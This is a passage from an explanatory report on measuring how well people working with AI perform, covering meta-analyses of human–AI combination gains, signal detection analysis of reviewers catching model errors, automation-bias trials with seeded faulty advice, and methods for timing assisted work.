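A follow-up trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether the physicians had used GPT-4 badly. The researchers gave GPT-4 standing instructions to work through a case with the clinician. Among the 70 clinicians who took part, those using two versions of this workflow scored 85% and 82%, against 75% for those without it. A better-designed exchange therefore seems to produce the assistance gain that was missing in the first diagnostic trial, but it did not produce a combination gain, because the AI alone scored 90%.

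### Pooled results from many experiments

The trials with physicians are typical of a much larger set of experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis covered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

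On average, assisted people did considerably better than unaided people (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever scored higher alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). The true loss may be slightly smaller, because this baseline always takes the higher of the two measured scores, and when the true scores are close, chance can make one look higher than it is.

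Results varied widely around this average. The combination beat both people and the AI when people were the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Combining people and AI led to losses on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options (*g* = −0.27). Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, showed a gain (*g* = 0.19), though it was not statistically significant by itself. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, although researchers had put much effort into both.

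Few of these results concern generative AI. About 85% came from tasks with fixed options, where the AI was typically a classifier that labelled an image or predicted an outcome. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, and the search for studies ended seven months after the release of ChatGPT.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the figures. Their results, reported in October 2026, cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As before, assisted people did better than unaided people (*g* = 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding eight outlying experiments reduced this shortfall to −0.20, which was still significant.

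The second estimate rests on much less evidence than the first. Of 451 experiments that compared assisted with unaided people, only 54 also tested the AI alone. The other 88% cannot show whether the person contributed anything. The agents may also have made mistakes. A second AI from a different developer checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and found no wrong averages or sample sizes, but no independent researchers have checked the work. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which usually don't cover the newest models.

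As before, people gained more from the AI when it was stronger than they were. Together, the two analyses suggest that a stronger model helps its users more but leaves them performing further below the model alone. If this pattern continues, studies of better models should report larger assistance gains and more negative combination gains.

The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, and larger gains from assistance where the AI gave explanations, which the earlier analysis had not found. The researchers treat both findings as hypotheses to test in new experiments, because they tested many such features without correcting for the number of comparisons. Division of labour is the more promising of the two because it plausibly helps by removing the need to choose between two complete answers, one from the person and one from the AI.

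*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that clinicians with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone. Assistance improved the quality of medical documents, but factual error rates remained at roughly 26% to 36%.

### How much people could still add

A person can only improve on a model if the two make different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often people and recent models do so. Paid online raters judged 3,957 items, deciding for example whether a factual claim was right, a chatbot was lying, or a plan for a robot was dangerous. Three people rated each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict. The researchers compared these verdicts with the answers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet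 and Google's Gemini.

Unaided raters were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. Perfect selection between Sonnet and Gemini would have reached only 74.9%, because the two models tended to make the same mistakes.

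These figures probably overstate what people could add in ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks on which models still did poorly. They excluded many candidate datasets because models already got almost everything in them right.

Shi and colleagues then tried two ways of helping the raters. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short justification. In the other, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks.

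Those averages don't show that the suggestions made the raters more like the models. On items that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, unaided raters were right 36.7% of the time, but raters who saw its suggestions were right only 20.6% of the time. For Gemini the figure fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On items the models got right, assisted raters did better than unaided ones. The suggestions thus removed many of the corrections that made the raters useful. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another.

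These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The researchers collected each condition in a separate study, and their records do not show whether they assigned people at random, so differences between the groups of raters may explain some of the change. On two datasets, the models could search the web when working alone but not when helping raters, which made the help worse than it might have been. The raters were also not specialists in the subjects they judged.

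The team also had people and models answer separately and used software to choose between their answers, mostly by comparing how confident each was. Across 260 combinations of dataset and method, even the best selection rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources, because neither people's nor models' confidence was a reliable enough sign of when they were wrong. Nobody has yet found a dependable way to achieve the possible 12.7-point gain.

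### The case for removing the person

These results support the argument for letting the model work alone when an organisation wants as many right answers as possible. If the assisted person scores lower than the model alone, the person's changes do more harm than good, and the person's time also costs money. Vaccaro and colleagues come close to this argument in their 2024 analysis. They conclude that, judged only by what the experiments measured, using the person or the AI alone would have been better on average than using the combinations studied.

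The argument does not require a perfect model, only one whose users spoil more than they repair, and it becomes stronger as models improve.

Goh and colleagues reject the view that their diagnostic trial supports removing the physician. Clinicians had chosen and summarised the facts in each vignette, so neither GPT-4 nor the physicians had to interview a patient, decide what to examine or notice what was missing from the record. The comparison is fair in that both received the same summaries, but it shows only that GPT-4 was better than the physicians at interpreting a case that a person had prepared. This supports using GPT-4 for that step, but not for the whole consultation.

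How much this matters depends on the job. A model reviewing a complete lease, including any amendments, already has most of what it needs. In medicine, chatbots are getting better at drawing out symptoms, so the objection may weaken there too. To settle the matter, a hospital would have to test the model on records as they arrive, with their gaps and contradictions.

Average scores also count a trivial mistake the same as a disastrous one. Suppose a model working alone summarises 1,000 leases and gets 20 wrong. Four of these errors would cost a client £100,000 each and the other 16 would cost £500 each, a total of £408,000. When lawyers review the drafts, 30 summaries are wrong, but only one error would cost £100,000 and the rest £500 each, so the total is £114,500. The reviewed summaries score lower than the model's own, but their errors cost almost three quarters less. Vaccaro and colleagues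 make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, and recommend measures that weight each error by how serious it is.

The example works only if lawyers are especially good at catching serious errors. They might be, since a missing break clause attracts more attention than a misspelt name. But in the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided raters recognised 89.7% of the dangerous robot plans, while raters with help from a model recognised 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the kind of help. An organisation that keeps people in the process to prevent disasters should measure whether they do. It could also ask them for a judgement before they see the model's answer, which Shi and colleagues recommend testing.

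The remaining objection is that someone has to answer for the decision. A client can sue a law firm and a patient can complain about a doctor, but neither can hold a model responsible. Defenders of removal can reply that someone can be responsible without checking every case. The director of a medical laboratory answers for thousands of machine-produced results by testing the machines and auditing samples. Defenders can also argue that a signature offers little protection if the person signing rarely notices errors, and that it may mainly determine who takes the blame.

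This reply is persuasive where an organisation can choose how to supervise its work. Where the law or a profession's rules require a human decision, the organisation cannot use the model alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues consider the assistance gain an appropriate measure. The combination gain is still worth calculating in such cases. If a hospital finds that its physicians score 16 points below the model they consult, it cannot replace them with the model, but it has good reason to find out which correct answers they are rejecting and to change how the model presents them.

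## Measuring whether people catch the model's errors

When physicians score below the model they consult, they may be rejecting too much good advice, accepting too much bad advice, or both. A hospital can't tell which from the combination gain. To find out, researchers give people a mix of correct outputs and outputs with known errors, and record how they respond to each.

### Building the test

Suppose the law firm wants to measure how well its lawyers check lease summaries. It starts by choosing 100 leases like those its clients sign, each summarized by the model the firm uses. A weaker model would probably make cruder errors, and the lawyers would catch a larger share of them than they do in their usual work.

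The test needs some summaries that contain errors. The firm can collect errors the model actually made by having experts compare existing summaries with the leases line by line. But experts can list only the errors they notice, so the list omits the ones that are hardest to spot, and the lawyers' catch rate looks better than it is.

The error count also depends on the method. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. A companion study, *One note in three* (2026), found a far smaller share of omissions in 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note. Its verification panel confirmed only 6.1% of suspected omissions, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications, so a more lenient panel would have reported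 different error counts for the same notes.

The alternative is to insert errors into correct outputs. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) gives typical rules. Each sentence may contain only one error, the error must be clinically plausible, and the report must still read naturally after a finding is removed. Replacing "normal" with "unremarkable" doesn't count as an error, because the meaning is the same. In a lease summary, changing a six-month notice period to three months would follow these rules, but changing it to sixty years would not, because anyone would spot it.

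Someone then has to check that the fault is there. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of one known fact from a clinical note, and only 71 attempts passed verification. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Almost a third of the facts the team mapped appeared in more than one place.

The next step is to grade how much each error matters, since a missed restoration clause could cost the client far more than a misspelt street name. Graders need a written scale for this. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the same clinical details without one, the models' agreement was only 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written scale it was 0.66, although that comparison used a different pair of models and a larger set of details.

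The people who plan the errors are also poor judges of their severity. *RadMatch* (2026) seeded radiology reports with errors intended to be clinically significant. Radiologists then graded 71% of the hallucinations (findings that the report should not have contained) as insignificant, because an extra finding is often harmless. Without these grades, the researchers would have treated the failure to catch many trivial errors as dangerous.

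The firm must then keep both the lawyers and whoever scores their work from knowing which summaries are faulty. It should mix in sound summaries so that it can measure the false alarm rate. The four radiologists in *RadMatch* did not know which reports the researchers had altered and saw them in shuffled order. In 32 readings of unaltered reports, they logged only three errors, none of them significant. But they were looking for errors, and a doctor who reads a report in order to treat a patient may notice fewer. A firm that wants to know how many errors its lawyers catch in ordinary work should therefore ask them to prepare each summary for the client, without telling them to look for errors.

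Finally, the firm scores noticing, locating and correcting separately. Suppose 20 of the 100 summaries are faulty, and the lawyers flag 15 of them. In three of those 15, they point to a passage that was right. In another, they find the incorrect figure but replace it with one that is also incorrect. They noticed 75% of the faulty summaries, located the error in 60% and corrected it in 55%. Only the 55% counts as *h* in the escape-rate formula, because a lawyer's vague suspicion doesn't help the director. The gaps between the three figures are still useful. If lawyers notice most errors but correct few, the firm should give them easier access to the lease, since more vigilance would not help much.

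### Wrong statements and missing ones

A faulty summary may contain an error of commission, where something is stated incorrectly, such as the three-month notice period, or an error of omission, where something is left out, such as the restoration clause. In research on automation bias, these terms refer to the reviewer's mistakes, but here they refer to faults in the output.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, treats the difference between errors in a draft and omissions from it as fundamental. A lawyer can catch a fabricated citation or a misquoted source by checking a legal database, but nothing in the draft points to a controlling precedent that the model overlooked. The paper argues that finding such a gap requires redoing the work, so reviewing the output is inadequate "even in principle".

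An experienced reader can sometimes notice that a summary has left something out without checking the original. A lawyer who has read hundreds of leases expects a summary to mention restoration, so she may notice that it's missing before she opens the lease. But she has to read the lease to find out that the summary omitted an unusual clause she had no reason to expect.

In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients and sent out many of the faulty drafts without correcting the errors planted in them. According to a summary by Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the objective errors and about the same share of the omissions.

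The rates may be similar because a physician who knows what a good reply contains can sense when something is missing. Or the physicians may not have been checking closely enough for the difference to matter. Fox and colleagues also cite two studies. In one, by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In the other, by Shen and colleagues, twelve radiologists found between 42% and 92% of missing words. Missing words are easier to find than missing facts, because the sentence around them no longer makes sense.

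Language models that check other models' work have much more trouble with omissions than with added or altered facts. Fox and colleagues gave such models, known as LLM judges, pairs of notes that differed in one fact. Counting ties as half, the judges scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the fault was an addition or alteration, depending on their setup, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would score 50%. Rewording the instructions did not solve the problem. The judges improved when they first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but even the best version flagged only 36.9% of notes with an omission.

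A law firm could apply this method by giving its lawyers a list of the clauses that every lease summary must cover. The lawyers could then check each summary against the list for missing clauses. Fox and colleagues tested the method only on models, so its effect on people is unknown.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer may catch few errors because she cannot tell faulty summaries from sound ones, or because she can tell but rarely objects. Signal detection theory separates these two causes.

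Suppose each summary arouses some suspicion in the lawyer. Faulty summaries arouse more on average, but some sound ones look odd and some faulty ones look fine. She objects whenever her suspicion passes a threshold. Her sensitivity, *d*′, is the difference between the average suspicion for faulty summaries and for sound ones, measured in standard deviations. Her criterion, *c*, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

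Researchers calculate both from the catch rate and the false alarm rate:

*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)]

The function *z* gives the point on the standard normal curve that has a given share of the area to its left. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(60%) is about 0.25 and *z*(5%) is about −1.64. Here *h* must be the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer notices, whether or not she corrects them. The two rates must describe the same decision, and a sound output contains nothing to correct.

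If a lawyer objects to 60% of faulty summaries and 5% of sound ones, her *d*′ is 0.253 + 1.645, or about 1.90, and her *c* is about 0.70. A *d*′ of 0 would mean she objected to faulty and sound summaries equally often. Her positive *c* means she is reluctant to object, whereas a *c* of 0 would put her threshold halfway between the averages.

Now suppose she becomes more reluctant to object, perhaps because colleagues complain about delays, and her *c* rises to 1.2 while her *d*′ stays the same. Rearranging the formulas gives *z*(*h*) = *d*′/2 − *c*, which is −0.25, so her catch rate falls to about 40%. Her false alarm rate falls to 1.6%. She can still tell faulty summaries from sound ones as well as before, but she objects less often. The firm should therefore make it easier for her to object rather than train her to read leases.

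A simple accuracy score would not reveal this change and could even rise because of it. If 10% of the summaries are faulty, the lawyer was right about 91.5% of the time before she became more reluctant to object and is right about 92.6% of the time afterwards, although she now lets through 50% more errors. If she never objected, she would still be right 90% of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the same theory to language models that supervise other models, similarly warns that a judge's accuracy can change because it has become better at telling good work from faulty work or because it has become more inclined to object.

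*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, some received a yes-or-no recommendation from GPT-4, which was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without getting a recommendation. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity (*d*′), but those who received recommendations needed less evidence before they said that a theme was present. Compared with people working alone, their criterion (*c*) was 0.19 lower with a recommendation only and 0.34 lower when an explanation came with it. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but this knowledge made no difference to their criterion.

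In that experiment a "hit" was finding a theme, so the results show that advice can move a threshold, but not how often people catch the AI's mistakes. The sign of *c* also depends on what a study treats as the signal. If the signal is a faulty output, a positive *c* means reluctance to object. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats correct advice as the signal, so a positive *c* there means a tendency to reject the AI's advice. An over-trusting reviewer would therefore have a positive *c* under the first definition and a negative *c* under the second.

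If a reviewer catches every error, *z*(*h*) is infinite, so researchers usually add half a case to each count. Pooling reviewers who have different thresholds tends to give a lower *d*′ than any of them has individually. A reviewer who sees only three faulty outputs can only have a catch rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, which is too coarse to measure her individual performance well.

### Why people miss rare errors

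In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching through images miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. Targets are also rare for baggage screeners, radiologists and anyone who checks a good language model's output for errors.

Part of it is a reasonable response to the odds. If only one summary in fifty is faulty, a slightly odd phrase is probably innocent, so it makes sense to demand more evidence before objecting. The appendix to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best criterion depends on sensitivity, on how common the signal is, and on what each kind of mistake costs. In the standard version of the theory, if *q* is the share of outputs that are faulty, the best criterion is:

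*c* = (1/*d*′) × ln[((1 − *q*)/*q*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed error)]

For a lawyer with a *d*′ of 1.90 who considers both mistakes equally costly, this gives:

| Share of summaries that are faulty | Best criterion | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 83% | 17% |
| 10% | 1.16 | 42% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 2.05 | 14% | 0.1% |

The lawyer in the bottom row is as perceptive as the one in the top row and makes as few wrong decisions as she can, yet she misses six of every seven errors. The firm would want to change how she weighs missed errors against false alarms. If a missed error counts as nine times as bad as a false alarm, her best strategy catches 83% of errors when 10% of the summaries are faulty and 52% when 2% are. Her catch rate still falls as errors become rarer, but much less steeply than when both mistakes count equally.

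Real reviewers are unlikely to calculate any of this. They may also stop looking sooner after a long run of sound summaries, which would lower their sensitivity as well as shift their threshold. Either way, a better model can make its remaining errors harder to catch, as in the earlier research on complacency with reliable machines.

The effect is a serious problem for error-detection studies, because most of them make errors far more common than a good tool would. When half of the outputs are faulty, participants soon become suspicious, and their catch rate may be much higher than it would be at work. To avoid this, the firm could add a few summaries with planted errors to ordinary work, at about the tool's natural error rate, and remove them before they reach a client. But at a rate of 2%, the lawyers would have to review 1,000 summaries to see 20 errors, so researchers with a limited budget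 seldom use this method.

### Seeded errors and natural ones

Seeded errors can be easier to catch than natural ones because they often contradict the surrounding text. If someone changes the notice period in one sentence of a lease summary but not the corresponding date in a later sentence, a lawyer can find the fault without opening the lease. When a model misreads the lease, the rest of its summary may be consistent with the mistake, so the lawyer would have to check the lease to find it.

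Seeded errors can also be harder to catch than the model's own, because a researcher who wants a demanding test will choose subtle errors, while models sometimes make blatant ones. Since researchers can raise or lower the catch rate by choosing different errors, catch rates from two studies are hard to compare unless both studies describe their errors in detail.

Fox and colleagues directly compared seeded and natural omissions, but with LLM judges rather than people. One judge scored the note as a whole, and the other listed the facts first and then checked the note for each one. The last column gives the *d*′ for each pair of rates.

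| Judge | Notes | Omissions flagged | False alarms | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-note score | Seeded | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.1 |
| Whole-note score | Real | 29.9% | 9.8% | 0.8 |
| Fact by fact | Seeded | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| Fact by fact | Real | 51.7% | 22.4% | 0.8 |

Both judges flagged far more of the natural omissions than of the seeded ones, but they also raised more false alarms, so the higher detection rates alone don't show that natural omissions are easier to catch. After adjusting for false alarms, the whole-note judge was better at telling faulty notes from sound ones when the omissions were natural than when they were seeded, while the fact-by-fact judge was worse. The fact-by-fact judge had looked clearly better on the seeded test, but the two were about equally sensitive on the real notes.

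An AI panel identified the omissions in the real notes, so the set includes only omissions that AI can find, and some of the notes counted as sound may have contained omissions that the panel missed. It would be sensible for a firm to collect natural errors first, to learn what kinds its model makes and how often, and then seed similar ones.

### Experiments with faulty advice

Many experiments give participants advice, some of it wrong, and measure how much worse they do, without asking them to find errors. In an early medical example, a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read images alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were simulated, so the researchers could decide in advance which ones would be wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the suggestions were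 wrong. However, it classes simulated reading experiments as evidence that can suggest a hypothesis but not establish it. Unlike the simulated system, a chatbot also gives reasons for its answer, which may make a wrong answer more persuasive.

Qazi and colleagues applied the design to language models in a trial later published in NEJM AI, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). Between June and August 2025, they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers randomly chose half of the physicians and put deliberate errors into the recommendations that group saw for three of the six vignettes. Three other physicians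 scored the answers without knowing which group each answer came from.

The physicians who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some faulty ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians who received faulty recommendations also ranked the right diagnosis first in fewer cases, 76.1% compared with 90.5%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

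Each faulty recommendation probably had a larger effect than these averages suggest, because half of the vignettes in the second group came with sound advice. If physicians in both groups did equally well on those three vignettes, the whole loss came from the other three and averaged 28 points there. Consulting the recommendations was also optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

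The trial has no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the faulty advice made physicians worse than they would have been alone. If unaided physicians would have scored 73% on these vignettes, the sound advice helped a great deal and the mixture of sound and faulty advice had no effect. If they would have scored 85%, the sound advice had no effect and the faulty advice caused the whole difference. The 14 points therefore combine lost benefit and harm in unknown proportions. The experiment on drug-prescribing alerts could separate the two because some participants worked without alerts. Unaided American physicians scored 74% in Goh and colleagues' diagnostic trial, but that score is not a reliable baseline here because the physicians and the cases were different.

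Qazi's team interprets the result as automation bias, which is plausible because the physicians had other references and were free to ignore the model. But the final score does not show whether a physician missed an error, noticed it but doubted her own judgment, or would have made the same mistake without the model's advice. The trial is good evidence that a short course on AI does not make physicians immune to bad advice, but without an untrained group it cannot show whether the course helped. A follow-up study, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested whether cues about the model's accuracy help.

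A small study of trainee radiologists shows more clearly what happens between noticing an error and correcting it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) had 20 residents decide how to manage 15 fictional, written breast-imaging cases. Each case came with an estimate of cancer risk, presented as an AI's. Every case had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points, and each resident saw only one version.

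Residents chose the right management in 84.0% of cases when the estimate was sound and 67.3% when it was wrong. Nearly all of the drop occurred among the ten residents in their first three years of training, whose accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. The ten senior residents' accuracy fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%.

The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The senior residents' median rating was 5 for sound estimates and 1 for wrong ones, while the junior residents' medians were 4 and 3. The juniors doubted the wrong estimates only weakly, and they chose the wrong management in more than half of those cases. When the patient had cancer, a wrong estimate reduced their accuracy from 92% to 48%. This study had no unaided condition either, and with ten residents in each group, a few unusually good or bad ones could have affected the comparison. The results suggest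 that experience protects people, at least against large errors in cases they know how to handle.

The illegal-content experiment in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) was larger, and it varied the kind of error and how the AI presented its advice. The researchers asked 450 people living in Germany to report illegal posts on an imitation social-media site. Each participant went through twelve posts, two of which broke German criminal law, and had to choose the legal provision that each of those two had broken.

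A third of the participants had no AI. Another third saw one suggested provision with a short justification. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. In both AI groups, the help was sound for one of the illegal posts and wrong for the other, and the researchers balanced the order across participants. When the help was wrong, the second AI group saw stronger arguments for the wrong provision than for the others.

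| Form of help | Right provision, sound help | Right provision, wrong help |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

People who saw arguments were far more likely to choose the right provision when the AI was wrong. They did slightly worse when it was right, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Near misses, such as suggesting the provision on incitement to crime for a post that was hate speech, reduced accuracy most. Suggestions unrelated to the post reduced it least, and overly broad ones fell in between. The arguments helped most against near misses. If Sekwenz and colleagues had tested only unrelated suggestions, they would have concluded that people resist wrong suggestions fairly well and that the arguments make little difference.

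Because the experiment included both sound and wrong help, it allows a rough signal detection analysis. If we count any departure from the single suggestion as an objection to it, the first AI group had a false alarm rate of 13.3% and a catch rate of at least 46.0%. The catch rate is a minimum because some participants may have rejected the wrong suggestion and then chosen another wrong provision. These rates give a *d*′ of about 1.0 and a *c* of about 0.6, compared with about 1.6 and 0.1 for the group that saw arguments. On these figures, the arguments helped people tell good help from bad and also made them less inclined to go along with it. The comparison is approximate because the group that saw arguments had no single suggestion to reject, and each participant gave only one answer with sound help and one with wrong help.

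When the AI's help was wrong, Sekwenz and colleagues compared accuracy only between the two AI groups, so their tests do not show whether a wrong suggestion is worse than no suggestion. They did compare all three groups, including the unaided one, on the written reasons participants gave for their reports. Trained coders found no reliable difference in the quality of these reasons, although people who saw arguments chose the right provision more often. Those people also worked more slowly. When the help was sound, their median decision took 236 seconds, compared with 204 seconds for people who saw a single suggestion.

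## Measuring decision time

The arguments that helped people resist wrong suggestions about illegal posts also slowed them down by about half a minute. Two careful researchers can time the same work and disagree about whether the model saved any time, because they start and stop the clock at different points or average the results differently.

### What the clock should include

The lawyer's decision time for the assisted summary was thirty minutes. She spent three minutes writing the prompt, one waiting for the model (the model response time), twenty checking the summary (the checking time) and six correcting it. If she needs forty minutes without the model, it saved her ten. The saving would be overstated as nineteen minutes if the prompt and corrections were left out, and as thirty-nine if only the model response time were counted.

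OpenAI announced that models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval benchmark roughly 100 times faster than experts. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) points out that this figure covers only the model's response time. On the subset of tasks with detailed timings, an expert needed 404 minutes, GPT-5 needed about 4.5, and reviewing an output took 109. If an expert reviews every output, the work can be at most 404 / (4.5 + 109), or about 3.6, times faster, even if no output needs repair. If the expert also redoes the 61% of tasks on which GPT-5's output was not rated better than an expert's, the limit falls to 1.12. The calculation leaves out the time spent writing prompts, so the true limit is probably lower.

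Timing must also start at the same point in every condition. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) compares a coding agent, a model that edits and runs code by itself, with people using other tools. The agent took less time than participants using GitHub Copilot, but the researchers had pasted ready-made task descriptions into the agent, whereas the participants' times included writing their own prompts, as the paper acknowledges. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of ten experienced developers, timing began when a developer had read the instructions and said they were ready, and ended when the code passed all the required tests. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it leaves out the time spent understanding the task, which a model might shorten or lengthen.

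Deciding when to stop timing is harder when the work passes to someone else. If the lawyer hands over her summary after ten minutes and a partner spends twenty-five correcting it, the firm has spent thirty-five minutes. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found this kind of transfer in records from 718 firms. Coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. When programmers used agents, their colleagues took longer to review the code, wrote more comments and sent more of it back for revision. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, the average time to review and merge a change rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days.

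Those days are elapsed time, and a change may spend most of them waiting in a queue, so they don't show how many hours the reviewers worked. A client waiting for a lease cares about elapsed time, while a firm paying salaries cares about working time. If an agent runs for two hours while the lawyer does something else, it adds two hours of elapsed time but almost no working time, so a study should report which it measured.

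Timing only the first task can miss problems that appear when someone returns to the work. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small web game with either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. All the students then extended their own game using only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent were no longer faster, and they understood their code much less well.

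### Idle periods, time limits and practice

Computer logs record when someone opened a draft and when they saved the final version, but not whether they took a break in between. Researchers therefore often discard long gaps, for example any five minutes without a keystroke or a click. But a lawyer reading a lease closely may not type or click for ten minutes. Checking a model's draft involves more reading and less typing than writing one from scratch, so the rule will probably delete more real work from the assisted condition and exaggerate the time saved. Screen recordings help, and researchers can also repeat the analysis with several cut-offs to see whether the result changes.

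Time limits can also hide how long slower participants would have taken. Suppose ten lawyers summarise a lease without a model and ten with one, and everyone must stop after an hour. Five of the unaided lawyers finish in 40 minutes, and the other five would need 90. All ten assisted lawyers finish in 45 minutes.

| Treatment of unfinished work | Unaided average | Assisted average | Apparent effect of the model |
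|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 40 minutes | 45 minutes | 13% more time |
| Count it as 60 minutes | 50 minutes | 45 minutes | 10% less time |
| Let everyone finish | 65 minutes | 45 minutes | 31% less time |

Leaving out unfinished work makes the model look harmful because it removes the slowest people from only one group. A study that needs a time limit can use survival analysis, a method from medical research, to compare the share of people in each group who have finished by each minute. This method treats an unfinished summary as one that took at least an hour, but it can't show how much longer the summary would have taken.

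People also get faster with practice. A lawyer new to the model may spend her first three leases learning how to prompt it, so a short study can miss a benefit that appears in the second week. The novelty can also wear off. She may also get faster for a worse reason, because she has come to trust the model and checks its output less. Researchers should give participants practice before timing them, randomise the order of the conditions, and check whether the difference between conditions changes from the first cases to the last.

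Researchers can't simply have a participant summarise the same lease twice, once with the model and once without, because she would already know the lease the second time. Most studies therefore time each task either with the model or without it, which limits the averages researchers can calculate.

### Three averages of the same times

Suppose the lawyer's times on two tasks were known both with and without the model.

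| Task | Unaided | Assisted | Assisted ÷ unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short letter | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.50 |
| Long lease | 100 minutes | 70 minutes | 0.70 |
| Both | 110 minutes | 85 minutes | 0.77 |

The mean of the two ratios is (1.50 + 0.70) / 2 = 1.10, so by this measure the model increased her time by 10%. The ratio of the means is 85 / 110 = 0.77, so by this measure it reduced her time by 23%. Both calculations are correct. The mean of the ratios gives the letter and the lease equal weight, whereas the ratio of the means gives the lease ten times as much because it takes ten times as long.

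The mean of the ratios can give contradictory results depending on which time is the denominator. Dividing unaided time by assisted time instead gives ratios of 0.67 and 1.43, whose mean is 1.05. By the original mean she is 10% slower with the model, but by the new one she is 5% slower without it.

The geometric mean avoids the contradiction. For two ratios, it is the square root of their product, here √(1.50 × 0.70) = 1.025, or 2.5% slower. Inverting the ratios always inverts their geometric mean, here to 1 / 1.025, so the comparison gives the same result in both directions.

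Researchers usually get the geometric mean by analysing the logarithms of times. Logarithms turn ratios into differences. The natural logarithms of 1.50 and 0.70 are 0.405 and −0.357, which average 0.024, and converting back gives 1.025 again. Logarithms also suit timing data because most tasks take a moderate time and a few take very long, so in an analysis of raw minutes one ten-hour task can outweigh dozens of short ones. They also suit the effect of a tool, which is more likely to save the same share of the time on each task than the same number of minutes.

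A manager who wants to know how many hours the firm will save needs the ratio of the means, which Lijo recommends for that reason. The geometric mean gives the proportional effect on a typical task. The mean of the ratios is the average percentage change per task, and calculating it requires timing every task both with and without AI. When each task is timed only once, a study can estimate the ratio of the means and the geometric mean from the group averages, but it can't determine the mean of the ratios.

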